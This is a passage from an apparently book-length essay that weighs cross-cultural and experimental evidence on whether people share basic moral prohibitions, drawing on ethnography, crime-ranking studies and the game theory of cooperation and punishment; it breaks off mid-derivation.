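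Other cases do not fit the pattern of honesty within the group and theft from outsiders. Pashtun adults in Swat encouraged children to steal from other houses and from one another, and considered success a sign of self-reliance. Sarakatsani shepherds in Greece admired an animal thief who got away with it, and even the victims did, but they did not think courage made the theft lawful. People can evidently admire a thief and still accept the rule the thief broke.

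Violence against outsiders could also bring honour. Prinz writes in *Is Morality Innate?* that among the Ilongot of the Philippines, a boy did not count as a man until he had taken the head of an innocent person from the next village, and that women cheered him when he came home. An ethnographer wrote in 1955 that the Gahuku-Gama of New Guinea did not consider it immoral to harm people outside their own social group. Among highland New Guinea groups that were constantly at war, 20% to 35% of recorded male deaths were homicides. By contrast, the !Kung San of southern Africa attached no value to fighting, and their heroes were healers.

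Societies have also left some of their own people unprotected. Curry and colleagues found that the rules about who could own what varied considerably, and that property sometimes included people. Where people can be owned, a rule against theft protects the slave's owner but not the slave, much like the law on killing slaves that Hart described. Some societies have treated rape as a form of theft, which makes the woman's husband or father the injured party. In ancient Rome, a father could legally abandon an unwanted newborn. Prinz adds that wife-beating and the corporal punishment of children are extremely widespread.

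Counting societies hides these differences. A valley of 500 people who kill any stranger they meet counts as one society with a rule against murder, and so does a state that protects 50 million people of many tribes and religions. But the people of the valley have shown only that they can live peacefully with a few hundred others they have known all their lives.

People also judge the same act more leniently when it happens elsewhere. After the first ratings, Fessler and colleagues asked participants to suppose that a local authority had said the act was not bad, then that it had happened long ago, and then that it had happened far away in another society. In all seven societies, people rated the acts as less bad when they were distant in time or place. In four of the seven, an authority's approval also made the acts seem less bad. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive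 harm in Seoul and Los Angeles* reports similar results from those two cities.

These findings are weaker evidence than the cases of raiding. People who judge a distant theft less harshly may still think it is wrong, and someone who cares little about a theft between two foreigners might never rob a foreigner. Some participants may also have changed their ratings because the interviewer kept asking about the same act. But the effect of authority fits what happens in wars, when leaders tell their followers that the usual rules do not apply to the enemy.

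### Is the shared rule empty?

Prinz concludes from cases like these that there is no universal prohibition against harm. His book *The Emotional Construction of Morals* defends moral relativism, the view that right and wrong depend on emotional responses that differ from culture to culture. His short Philosophy Now article, *Morality is a Culturally Conditioned Response*, summarizes his case and adds the examples of Roman crowds watching people fight to the death in amphitheatres and of cannibalism, for which the anthropologist Peggy Reeves Sanday found evidence in 34% of the cultures in one sample.

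Prinz argues that a universal rule against harm has no content if its defenders treat differences between societies as different exceptions to it. Cultures have permitted harm as punishment, for conquest, for beauty and for fun, and he sees no principle that would limit the list. The rule then requires only that people avoid harm except where it is allowed. A rule of that form would hold in every society for any other activity, such as dancing.

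The objection seriously challenges the claim that societies share the basic prohibitions, because those prohibitions cover only *unprovoked* violence and may protect only members of one's *own group*. Societies differ on what counts as provocation and who belongs to the group. By local standards, a Pashtun man who killed over an insult had been provoked, and a Roman slave was not a full member of society. If societies could stretch these terms without limit, any society would satisfy the definition, and the agreement between them would mean nothing.

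The rule does have content, though, if it excludes some acts everywhere. Suppose Ann kills her neighbour Bilal because she wants his tools. Bilal is an adult in good standing who has done nothing to her, and nobody has declared him an enemy. Prinz gives no example of a society that would accept this. The victims in his examples are mostly outsiders, offenders, people of low standing such as wives and children, or willing participants in a dangerous game or ritual. Societies also treat harming differently from dancing, which usually needs no reason. Someone who kills a neighbour has to give a reason that others will accept, and wanting the neighbour's tools does not seem to be such a reason anywhere.

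Theft is a slightly harder case, since people in Chuuk and Swat admired some thefts within their own communities. But even in Chuuk, most of the evidence shows that people thought property deserved respect. A group that admires an occasional daring theft still has a rule against theft, because the theft would not seem daring without the rule.

Prinz accepts that most cultures prohibit some harms. He explains this by saying that a society needs such rules to be stable, that people seldom gain by hurting one another, and that they tend to care about those whose company they enjoy. He is arguing mainly against the idea that people are born with a moral rule against harm. Someone could agree with him and still think that societies share the basic prohibitions in a limited form, which protects members in good standing from unprovoked attack, robbery and betrayal by other members. The evidence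 is strongest for robbery. For killing, it consists mainly of scattered cases and the lack of a clear counterexample.

Counting the societies that have such a limited rule overstates the support for the tolerance claim, because a group can choose whom to protect. Curry and colleagues mention expelling heretics as one way groups deal with people whose beliefs they regard as impure. A village that drives out its heretics and raids the next valley may strictly forbid murder, but its members have not had to live with people who want something very different.

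## Do individuals agree on what counts as a serious wrong?

Ordinary people rank thefts, assaults and killings in much the same order by the punishment each deserves. They agree far less about drugs, prostitution and abortion. The reliability claim is about what individuals accept, so their judgements are a more direct test of it than an ethnographer's report that a society condemns theft, which may reflect mainly the opinions of its elders.

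### Ranking 24 crimes

The legal scholar Paul Robinson and the psychologist Robert Kurzban ran the best-known test of whether people agree on what counts as a serious wrong, published in *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice* (2007). They asked each participant to rank 24 short crime stories by how much punishment the offender deserved. In the least serious story, John takes two whole pies from an all-you-can-eat buffet for a friend, although the owner's posted rules forbid it. In the most serious, John kidnaps an eight-year-old girl for ransom, rapes and tortures her, and strangles her after her parents have paid. The others include fraud, burglary, robbery and careless killings, some complicated by self-defence, threats or mental illness.

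Participants agreed on 96% of the comparisons between two cases, according to Robinson, in *Criminal Law's Core Principles*. Robinson also gives a Kendall's W of 0.95. This statistic measures how similarly a group of people rank the same things. Each case has a total, which is the sum of the ranks that people gave it. When people agree, some cases have very high totals and others very low ones, and when they disagree the totals bunch together. If *m* people rank *n* cases,

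W = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)),

where *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each total and the average total. W is 1 if everyone gives the same order and 0 if all the totals are equal.

Suppose Ann and Bilal both rank a stolen pie, a beating and a murder as 1, 2 and 3, and Chen ranks them 2, 1 and 3. The totals are 4, 5 and 9, and their average is 6. *S* is the sum of the squared differences from that average, 4 + 1 + 9 = 14, so *W* is (12 × 14) / (9 × 24), or about 0.78.

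*The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice* (Jones, Robinson and Kurzban, 2007) compares 0.95 with results from other ranking tasks to show how high it is.

| What people ranked | W |
|---|---|
| Groups of spots, by brightness | 0.95 |
| 24 crimes, by deserved punishment | 0.95 |
| Eight travel destinations, by attractiveness | 0.52 |
| Top ten economics journals, by quality | 0.40 |
| Top 20 economics journals, by quality | 0.10 |

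The comparison favors the crimes because they are easier to rank. The top 20 economics journals are all good, so economists have to make fine distinctions, while the crimes range from taking two pies to murdering a child. Disagreement about close cases also barely lowers W. If the 24 crimes fell into four bands of six, from trivial to atrocious, and people agreed on the order of the bands but ordered the crimes within each band at random, W would still be about 0.94. But people would then agree on only about 89% of the comparisons between two cases. The 96% that Robinson reports therefore suggests that his participants agreed on more than the broad bands.

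The participants were not a good sample of humanity, or even of Americans. By Robinson's figures, 91% were white and 94% had at least a four-year degree. He and Kurzban also found very high agreement in an online follow-up.

In *Putting Desert in Its Place*, Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein (2013) tested 12 of the stories on a more varied group of 530 people. The 264 who read the original versions had a W of 0.84. The other 266 read the same stories with a new fact added to six of them, such as an apology or an earlier conviction, and their W was 0.82. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein give Robinson and Kurzban's own figure as 0.88, possibly from the online follow-up.

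The researchers presented the stories in pairs and asked which offender deserved more punishment. The table shows how many people chose the second offender in each pair, with and without the new fact.

| Crimes compared | New fact | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing pies; stealing a T-shirt | T-shirt thief apologises and pays | 94% | 59% |
| Stealing a drill; stealing a microwave | Drill thief has served time for a similar theft | 75% | 19% |
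| Slap in a store; head-butt at a football game | Head-butter completes anger therapy | 75% | 37% |
| Assault at a station; robbery and beating | Station attacker vows to do it again | 80% | 48% |
| Death by pit bull; death of a baby in a car | Dog owner hides the dogs | 78% | 67% |
| Burning a woman to death; rape and killing of a child | Woman's killer is a psychopath | 91% | 89% |

Even without the new facts, an average of 18% of people disagreed with the majority about each pair. Adding these facts reversed the majority view in three of the six pairs and shrank the majority in the first pair from 94% to 59%, yet W hardly changed. People can agree almost perfectly that murder is worse than shoplifting and still disagree about which of two shoplifters is worse. Participants' opinions about the killings were the most stable.

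People who agree on how crimes rank in seriousness still disagree about the size of the penalty. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein offered 30 options, from no liability to the death penalty. Among people who read the original stories, only 20% chose the most popular sentence for the microwave thief. For the baby's death, about 95% of answers fell between two weeks in prison and execution. Robinson (2013), in *Judgments about Justice as a Human Universal*, accepts that people disagree about specific sentences and argues only that they agree about relative blame. The size of the penalty still matters a great deal for third-party punishment, because a penalty that one neighbour thinks is fair may seem to another to be a new injustice.

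A ranking only puts acts in order, so it also cannot show which of them people think are wrong at all. *Realism, Punishment, and Reform* (Robinson, Jones and Kurzban, 2010) explains that the buffet story was a deliberate borderline case. Nearly all participants agreed on where it belonged in the order, but they disagreed about whether John had done anything the criminal law should punish.

### Where people disagree

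In a second experiment, Robinson and Kurzban used 12 stories about subjects that Americans argue about in public. The legal scholar Orin Kerr, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, lists drunk driving, drug offences, late-term abortion and prostitution among them. This time people's rankings varied widely. Of the participants, 21.9% would have assigned no liability for using marijuana, 23.4% for prostitution and 42.2% for bestiality, although all three were illegal. These percentages match 14, 15 and 27 people in a sample of 64.

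Prostitution and abortion were also among the subjects on which countries differed most in the World Values Survey. Laws on such matters vary too. The psychologist Daniel Sznycer and the legal scholar Carlton Patrick point out that homosexuality, interracial marriage and the sale of alcohol have been crimes in some places and times but not in others.

Much of this disagreement need not threaten cooperation, since people who disapprove of a neighbour's divorce can still trust the neighbour not to rob them. It becomes more dangerous when people think a sexual offence justifies violence. If one family believes that adulterers deserve to die and another does not, they also disagree about which killings are murder.

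### Were the cases chosen to produce agreement?

In *Some Realism about Punishment Naturalism* (2010), the legal scholars Donald Braman, Dan Kahan and David Hoffman argued against the idea that people share detailed intuitions about crime. They cited research showing deep disagreement about which acts are wrong and how wrong they are, even in cases of violence and taking, where people were supposed to agree. Americans divide over whether a battered woman who kills her husband in his sleep is a murderer, and over whether a man may kill an attacker he could easily have fled. They also disagree about whether a student who has sex with a woman despite her repeated objections is a rapist, whether squatters can gain a right to property, and whether friends may share copies of songs.

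Robinson and colleagues replied that they had never claimed agreement about every case. They had built the 24 stories only from principles they already knew almost everyone accepted, such as that injuring a person is worse than damaging property, or that deliberate harm is worse than careless harm. They wanted to know whether this agreement would carry over to complicated individual cases, and they found that it did. In one story, a thief takes a clock radio from a car. They said people would have agreed less if the thief had taken the ashes of the owner's father, because people differ about how much such ashes are worth. On this account, the "core" of wrongdoing is by definition whatever draws high agreement across social groups.

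Braman and his colleagues also discussed someone who can reach a best friend's wedding only by stealing a bus ticket, a theft that Americans might condemn and Indians might excuse. In Robinson and colleagues' view, both groups think that taking the ticket needs a justification, and they differ only on whether a wedding is important enough to justify it.

Some apparent moral disagreements may also be disagreements about facts. *Disagreements about Justice* (2013) argues that ambiguous stories make people disagree about what happened, even when they would assign the same blame if they agreed on the facts. For example, two jurors may both accept self-defence as a justification but disagree about how much danger a battered woman was in.

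Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2010), in *A Core of Agreement*, argued that people's values shape what they believe the facts are. They cited the psychologist Mark Alicke's finding that people adjust their views about causation, intention and harm to fit their wider social norms. In their own studies, people with different values disagreed about whether a woman had consented to sex and how much a driver fleeing the police was to blame. If this is right, people who share a rule will keep disagreeing about who has broken it, and more information may not resolve the disagreement.

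If the core is defined as whatever people agree about, "people agree about the core" is true by definition, however small the core is. But it is still an empirical finding that a core exists and that it contains ordinary robberies, beatings and killings. Robinson and colleagues thought it was impossible to produce equally high agreement on the contested stories by changing the facts, and they challenged their critics to try. Braman and colleagues did not take up the challenge. They granted that the 24 stories measure something on which diverse people agree, and said that their only empirical point was that people divide over what counts as murder, rape or fraud.

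The contrast between the two experiments still comes partly from the design, since Robinson and Kurzban chose one set of stories for its agreed principles and the other for its public controversy. The contrast therefore cannot show how much real wrongdoing belongs to the core. Robinson notes that the kinds of offence in the 24 stories make up 94.9% of the offences committed in the United States. But assault is one of those kinds, and it includes both an attack on a sleeping stranger and a fight in which each man says the other started it. To judge how well a community's members agree, one would need to know how often their actual quarrels resemble that kind of fight.

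Different measures also suit different purposes. Jones and Kurzban (2010), in *Intuitions of Punishment*, observe that languages have very different words for "dog", but nearly all of them have one. Similarly, people differ greatly in their verdicts on hard cases but hardly at all on whether unprovoked injury is wrong. Jones and Kurzban also complain that their critics' theory predicts some agreement and some disagreement without specifying where, so no result could refute it. Their own theory predicts that judgements about physical harm, theft and cheating will be harder to change than other moral judgements, which could turn out to be false. The argument for the reliability claim depends on this kind of stability, whether the judgements are innate or learned.

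### Agreement about a word

Because "murder" means wrongful killing, someone who approves of killing heretics can agree that murder is wrong but deny that killing a heretic is murder. A questionnaire that asks whether "stealing" is justifiable has the same weakness, because anyone who thinks it is fair to take something in a particular case will probably not call it stealing.

Robinson and Kurzban's stories mostly avoid this problem by describing what the offender did. Participants don't have to decide what "murder" means before judging a man who strangles a child. They could have disagreed about such a case, so their agreement is evidence of shared judgments about wrongdoing.

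Theft is harder to describe without assuming that it is wrong. Robinson and colleagues doubt that any society could see nothing wrong with taking another person's property without consent, but they accept that cultures differ considerably about what counts as "another's property". A thing is Bilal's property partly because other people may not take it without his permission. So a universal rule against taking other people's property might amount to little more than a rule against taking whatever local rules forbid people to take.

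Two people can accept all the same basic prohibitions and each be sure that the other has broken them. Suppose Bilal leaves a ladder in the lane for a month. Ann thinks he has abandoned it and takes it home. Bilal thinks she has stolen it, so he breaks into her shed to get it back and pushes her aside when she tries to stop him. Ann now believes that he has robbed and attacked her without provocation. Shared rules could prevent the quarrel only if Ann and Bilal also agreed about when a ladder is abandoned, or accepted someone else's decision about it.

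### Ancient laws and other cultures

A better test would use acts that researchers had not invented to produce agreement. In *Hammurabi in the genome*, Sznycer and Patrick describe a 2020 study in which they used offences from two ancient legal codes, the Laws of Eshnunna (Mesopotamia, about 3,800 years ago) and the Tang Code (China, about 1,400 years ago). Participants with no legal training read the offences without the punishments and judged how serious each one was. The offences they judged more serious tended to carry heavier punishments in the ancient codes. According to UCF's *New study offers clues to origin of laws*, the participants lived in different countries, so the match was not limited to one modern culture.

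Sznycer and Patrick chose codes that had survived reasonably complete and had punishments they could put on a single scale, which ruled out codes that mixed penalties such as exile and burning. These requirements have no obvious connection with whether modern readers would agree with the punishments, and the lawmakers of Eshnunna and Tang China could not have picked offences to suit a modern theory. The study is therefore much less open than Robinson and Kurzban's to the charge that the researchers selected cases for agreement.

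The correlation still measures only relative seriousness. A reader who thinks gambling is harmless and killing is terrible will put them in the same order as a Tang official who thought both were crimes. Participants matched the code on this comparison, ranking beating someone to death in a fight above betting goods on games of chance. A few such easy comparisons can produce a positive correlation even when people disagree about many of the offences in between.

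The largest mismatch that Sznycer and Patrick describe concerns a master who kills a slave who has committed no offence. The Tang Code punished this with one year of penal servitude or a fine of 20 *chin* of copper, but the modern participants considered it very serious. The participants and the Tang lawmakers could therefore broadly agree on how to rank offences and still differ greatly about this killing, because they disagreed about how much the victim mattered.

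Direct comparisons between living cultures also show agreement. Robinson cites a study in which Graeme Newman asked 2,360 people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia to rate serious offences on a 12-point scale. The rankings were generally similar across countries. The study covers a much wider range of cultures than the sample of American graduates, although all six countries were large states with courts and police.

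Ethnographic evidence from other kinds of society casts doubt on at least one of the principles behind the 24 stories. Robinson and colleagues treat it as widely accepted that a deliberate killing is worse than a careless one. But *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* describes many societies with blood revenge in which a victim's family may retaliate whether the killing was deliberate, accidental or even in self-defence. A family that seeks revenge for an accidental death and an American juror both consider the death serious, but the juror would excuse the person who caused it and convict the relative who took revenge.

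## Can cooperation work among people who want different things?

Game theory supports a limited version of the tolerance claim. Repeated dealings, punishment and reputation can keep people honest whatever they plan to do with their gains. But all three work poorly on people who want others to suffer, and reputation also works poorly when people disagree about who has behaved well.

### Thieves, knaves and devils

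In Plato's *Republic* (trans. Paul Shorey, *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930), Thrasymachus claims that injustice is stronger and more profitable than justice. When Socrates questions him, he admits that a city, an army or a gang of thieves could not accomplish anything if its members wronged one another. Socrates concludes that successful robbers must have some justice in them, or they would have robbed each other as well as their victims.

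Thieves don't accept a general rule against theft, but they need a rule against stealing from each other. Whether following it shows any justice in them depends on why they do it. In a note to the passage, Shorey cites Locke's view that thieves keep such rules as a convenience within their own communities, and that this doesn't prove anyone is born with principles of justice. In the terms used here, Locke thought the thieves complied with the rule without accepting it. The gang is an easy case for cooperation, because its members all want loot and each needs the others to get it.

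Hume considered someone harder to deal with, the "sensible knave", in the conclusion (Section 9) of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). The knave agrees that society needs property and that honesty is generally the best policy, but he notices that a particular dishonest act might make him much richer without doing society any real damage. So he follows the general rule and takes advantage of all the exceptions.

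Hume admitted that it would be difficult to convince such a man. He replied that honest people hate treachery and value their peace of mind, and that even a successful knave gives up his integrity for "worthless toys and gewgaws". These replies can persuade only someone who already cares about having a good character. Hume also observed that knaves who mean to cheat in moderation often give in to a larger temptation, get caught and lose everyone's trust. This risk should worry anybody who needs to be trusted, whatever else they want, but a careful enough knave can ignore it.

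Kant argued in *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, a supplement to his 1795 essay on peace, that the problem of organising a state can be solved even for a race of devils, if they are intelligent. Each devil needs general laws for his own preservation but secretly wants to exempt himself from them. A good constitution sets these selfish intentions against one another, so that the devils behave in public as if they had none. Kant expected good morals to come from a good constitution, rather than the reverse.

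Kant's devils are much like Hume's knave, except that all their neighbours are knaves too. They want to survive, so threats can influence them, unlike Hart's devils. Kant says little about who would run the devils' state. A devil appointed as a judge would take bribes whenever he expected to get away with it, so other devils would have to watch him, and they would need a reason to do so.

### Dealing with the same people again

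Ann and Bilal, the neighbours with unlocked sheds, have a reason to be honest if they expect to live side by side for years. In the original game, a player gets 5 points for stealing from an honest neighbour (the temptation, *T*), 3 if both are honest (the reward, *R*), 1 if both steal (the punishment, *P*) and 0 for being honest while the other steals.

Suppose they play every week. Let *δ* (delta) be what a point next week is worth to Ann today. If *δ* is 0.9, a point in two weeks is worth 0.81 points today. A low *δ* may mean that Ann is impatient, or that she may move away before next week. Bilal is honest until Ann steals from him, and he steals from her every week after that.

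If Ann is always honest, the total value of her points is

*R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − *δ*).

If she steals, she gets *T* this week. Bilal then steals every week, so she may as well steal too, and she gets *P* each week from then on. The total is

*T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*).

Honesty is at least as good as theft if

*R*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives *R* ≥ *T* − *δT* + *δP*, and rearranging gives

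*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. If Ann's *δ* is 0.6, honesty is worth 7.5 points to her and theft 6.5. If it is 0.4, honesty is worth 5 and theft about 5.7, so she steals.

The condition does not depend on what the points represent. Ann may want her tools for earning money, and Bilal may want his for building a shrine. Doubling all of Ann's payoffs, or adding 10 to each, leaves the fraction unchanged, so nobody has to work out whether a shrine matters more than an income. Each neighbour only has to be patient enough for their own payoffs. This is probably the best theoretical argument for the tolerance claim.

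Cooperation of this kind still needs a good deal of patience, and it needs more when people respond to theft more forgivingly. Suppose that instead of retaliating permanently, Bilal does whatever Ann did the week before, a strategy known as tit for tat. Ann can then steal one week, be honest the next while Bilal steals from her, and start again, earning 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. With a *δ* of 0.6, this is worth about 7.8 points, more than the 7.5 she gets from honesty. Tit for tat keeps her honest only if her *δ* is at least 2/3.

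The neighbours must also not know when their dealings will end. If both know that Ann is moving out in ten weeks, neither has anything to lose by stealing in the last week. Since both will steal then, neither has anything to lose by stealing in the ninth week, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week. People in experiments rarely reason this way in the early rounds, which suggests that many of them are not purely selfish or do not expect others to be.

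Spite is a more serious problem than impatience. As before, let *w* be the weight Ann gives to Bilal's points. Her payoff for stealing from an honest Bilal stays at 5, because he gets nothing. Mutual honesty is worth 3 + 3*w* to her and mutual theft 1 + *w*, so she needs a *δ* of at least

(2 − 3*w*)/(4 − *w*).

| Ann's weight on Bilal's points (*w*) | Stealing from honest Bilal | Both honest | Both steal | Lowest *δ* that keeps her honest |
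|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| −1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

If Ann is mildly generous, she needs hardly any patience to stay honest. At a *w* of −1, she cares only about how far ahead of Bilal she is. She is level with him whether both are honest or both steal, so his retaliation leaves her no worse off than mutual honesty would. She would stay honest only if next week mattered to her exactly as much as this week and there were no chance of her moving away.

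### What a punishment has to outweigh

Withdrawing cooperation is a clumsy way to punish a free rider in a larger group, because it hurts the honest members too. Punishing the free rider directly is often better. The earlier public goods game, in which four players have 20 tokens each and every token contributed pays each player 0.4 tokens, shows how much punishment is needed to deter free riding.

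If everyone contributes everything, each player gets 32 tokens. If Ann alone contributes nothing, the project holds 60 tokens and pays everyone 0.4 × 60 = 24. Ann also keeps her own 20, for a total of 44, so she gains 12 tokens by free riding and each of the others loses 8.

Suppose the others can then buy punishment points. Each point costs the buyer 1 token and takes 3 from Ann. Four points take 12 tokens from her, which cancels her gain, and any more would leave her worse off than if she had contributed.

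That calculation assumes Ann cares only about her own tokens. Suppose she is spiteful, and a token off the others' average pleases her as much as a token of her own. She then wants to maximise her lead, her own tokens minus the others' average. When everyone contributes, her lead is 0. When she free-rides, it is 44 − 24 = 20. With *k* punishment points, she has 44 − 3*k* tokens. The three punishers have paid *k* tokens between them, so their average is 24 − *k*/3. Her lead is

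(44 − 3*k*) − (24 − *k*/3) = 20 − (8/3)*k*,

which falls to 0 when *k* is 7.5.

| Situation | Ann's tokens | Others' average | Ann's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes | 32.0 | 32.0 | 0 |
| Ann free-rides, no punishment | 44.0 | 24.0 | 20.0 |
| Ann free-rides, 4 points | 32.0 | 22.7 | 9.3 |
| Ann free-rides, 7.5 points | 21.5 | 21.5 | 0 |

Spite nearly doubles the punishment the group needs, because Ann enjoys seeing each of the others lose 8 tokens when she free-rides and seeing them spend tokens to punish her.

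More spite makes matters worse quickly. If Ann gives the others' average loss a weight of *s*, free riding is no better for her than contributing when

*k* = (36 + 24*s*)/(9 − *s*).

This gives 4 points when *s* is 0 and 7.5 when it is 1. When *s* is 3, each token another player loses is worth a token to her, and it gives 18 points. Those points would cost her 54 tokens, but she has only 44, so the group could deter her only if it could also take something she brought from outside the game. If *s* is 9 or more, no punishment would work, however much she owned, because she would enjoy the punishers' costs at least as much as she minded her own losses.

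Somebody has to pay to punish even an ordinary free rider. If the others will never meet Ann again, a selfish player will not spend any tokens on punishing her. If they keep playing with her, punishment that persuades Ann to contribute is worth 8 tokens a round to each of them, but selfish players may still wait for someone else to pay for it, which is the second-order free-rider problem again.

Many real people do pay to punish others. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), 112 students played this game for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some stayed in the same group of four for each set of ten rounds, and the rest joined a new random group every round. The students were anonymous and could not build up individual reputations. Each punishment point cut the target's income for the round by 10%. The first two points cost the punisher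 1 token each, and further points became steadily more expensive.

A lone free rider with 44 tokens would lose 13.2 to three punishment points, more than the 12 gained by free riding. Three people could buy one point each, spending 3 tokens in all. The option to punish made a large difference, though it would have made none if all players were purely selfish, because they would refuse to buy points and everyone could foresee this.

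| Groups | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment | Last round without punishment | Last round with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same members every round | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New members every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In the groups that stayed together, 82.5% of the students contributed all 20 tokens in the last round with punishment. In the last round without it, 53% of the same students contributed nothing. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible and dropped as soon as it no longer was, so the threat of punishment evidently mattered, not only the experience of it.

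Players punished a group member more heavily the less that person gave compared with the rest of the group. In the groups that stayed together, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which would take away about two-thirds of their income for the round. Students also sometimes punished people who had given more than average, though much less heavily, and punishing above-average givers is common in some societies.

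High contributions don't guarantee high earnings, because every punishment destroys tokens belonging to both the punisher and the person punished. Punishment raises a group's earnings only if the threat alone is usually enough to make people contribute.

Fehr and Gächter attribute the willingness to punish mainly to anger. An angry person will punish free riders without calculating whether doing so is profitable, which makes the threat believable. The threat can get people with many different aims to cooperate, but only if enough members of the group care about more than their own income and, in particular, want to hurt free riders.

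### When a few people decide the outcome

One selfish member can stop a group of mostly decent people from cooperating, but the same group can cooperate fully under different rules. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) explains this by assuming that some people care about equality and others only about themselves. The economic environment determines which type decides the outcome.

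In their model, fair-minded people dislike having less than others and, to a smaller extent, dislike having more. In a group of four, such a person's satisfaction is

own tokens − *α* × (total shortfall)/3 − *β* × (total lead)/3,

where the shortfall adds up how far the person is behind each player who has more, and the lead adds up how far he or she is ahead of each player who has less. Let *α* be 1 and *β* be 0.7 for everyone who is fair-minded. In the public goods game everybody gets the same return from the project, so someone who contributes 1 token less than another player ends up 1 token ahead of that player.

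Suppose first that Ann, Bilal, Chen and Dora are all fair-minded and contribute everything. If Ann keeps one token, she gains 0.6 tokens. But she is then 1 token ahead of each of the other three, which she dislikes as much as losing 0.7 × 3/3 = 0.7 tokens. So she prefers to contribute, and so do the others.

If Eve, who is selfish and contributes nothing, replaces Dora, Ann still gains 0.6 tokens by keeping one. She now gets ahead of only Bilal and Chen, so she loses 0.7 × 2/3, or about 0.47. She also closes her gap with Eve by 1 token, which is worth 1 × 1/3, or about 0.33. Ann gains 0.93 in total and loses 0.47, so she keeps the token. Bilal and Chen reason the same way, and contributions fall to zero. The three fair-minded people act as if they were selfish because they refuse to let the fourth exploit them.

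When punishment is at the earlier price, 1 token to take 3, the result reverses. If Eve free-rides, she has 44 tokens and the others have 24. Suppose Ann, Bilal and Chen each buy 2.5 points, so that all four end up with 21.5 tokens. Ann could save a token by buying one point fewer, but Eve would then be 2 tokens ahead of her, which would bother Ann as much as losing 1 × 2/3, or 0.67, tokens. Ann would also be 1 token ahead of Bilal and Chen, which would bother her as much as losing 0.7 × 2/3, or 0.47. The total is about 1.13, more than the token she would save, so Ann does her share of the punishing. Eve can foresee this, so she contributes everything and gets 32 tokens instead of 21.5, and nobody has to punish her.

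According to Fehr and Gächter, the model implies that even a minority of fair-minded people can enforce full cooperation when punishment is possible. But punishment has to be cheap enough. If Ann were the only punisher, each token she spent would bring her 2 tokens closer to Eve but put her 1 token behind each of the two bystanders. At this price the two effects cancel out and Ann is left a token poorer, so she would not punish unless she had an ally or punishment were cheaper.

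Cooperation would decline even without free riders, although the example makes selfish people look like the main cause of failure. The experiment with 44 students suggested this decline, and Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) confirmed it in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*. Fehr and Schmidt's survey of 12 experiments without punishment seems to fit the explanation that selfish people are the main cause, since average contributions began at 40% to 60% of the tokens and 73% of the 1,042 participants gave nothing in the last round.

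They had 140 students in Zurich fill in the same kind of contribution table. This time 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% free riders. The students also played ten rounds in randomly changing groups and guessed beforehand what the others would give. Contributions fell in all six sessions.

Fischbacher and Gächter then used simulations to separate the possible causes of the decline. The students' expectations adjusted gradually to what they saw, and did not fall on their own. Contributions stayed at the initial level of 8 tokens when the simulated players exactly matched what they expected others to give, but fell much as in the real experiment when the players followed the students' actual tables. Giving every simulated player the same average table, so that nobody was a free rider, produced almost the same decline until the last few rounds.

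The average table was roughly

contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × others' average contribution.

If each player expects the others to repeat what they gave in the previous round, the average contribution falls from 8 tokens to about 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1, and settles near 1.7. Free riders speed up the decline because their zeros lower the average, but conditional cooperators who give less than they expect from others would cause a decline even without free riders.

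Low contributions are therefore poor evidence that a group contains many selfish people. Groups with the same mixture of objectives may cooperate or not, depending on whether anyone can punish. This supports the tolerance claim, because rules are easier to change than people. However, the students in these experiments all wanted money and the game gave them nothing else to fight over, so the results concern different degrees of selfishness more than different aims.

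### Reputation and shared judgements

Strangers who will never meet again can still cooperate if people hear how others have behaved. In indirect reciprocity, Ann helps Bilal, and Chen later helps Ann because he has heard about it. Suppose that the helper loses 1 point and the person helped gains 3. If there is a probability *q* that the next person Ann depends on will know what she did and treat her accordingly, helping Bilal gains her 3*q* points on average. She has a selfish reason to help him if 3*q* is more than 1, which means *q* is above one-third. Like the condition for repeated play, this does not depend on what Ann wants the help for.

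Cooperation depends on how people judge someone who refuses to help. If every refusal damaged a person's reputation, people who refused to help a known cheat would suffer for it, and cheats would go on receiving help. A community therefore has to distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones. Under a strict rule that theorists call stern judging, people approve of those who help the good or refuse to help the bad, and disapprove of those who do the opposite.

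But observers can apply this rule correctly only if they agree about who is good. Suppose Bilal gives Dov a ladder, and Ann, who doesn't know this, sees Dov take it. She thinks Dov is a thief and refuses to help him. Chen agrees, so he approves of her refusal. Bilal thinks she has wronged an honest man, and the next week he refuses to help her. Chen sees Bilal turn away a good neighbour and decides that Bilal is bad. The disagreement about Dov has led to one about Ann and then to a quarrel between Chen and Bilal, though they all follow the same rule and none of them has tried to cheat.

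Even very rare mistakes have this effect eventually. Under stern judging, two observers who see the same act will agree about the person who did it if they agreed about the person it was done to. They will disagree if they disagreed about that person. If exactly one of them misreads the act, this is reversed. Let *A* be the share of cases in which two observers agree, and let *e* be the chance that exactly one of them misreads an act. After everyone has acted and been judged again, the new share is

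*A*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *A*)*e*.

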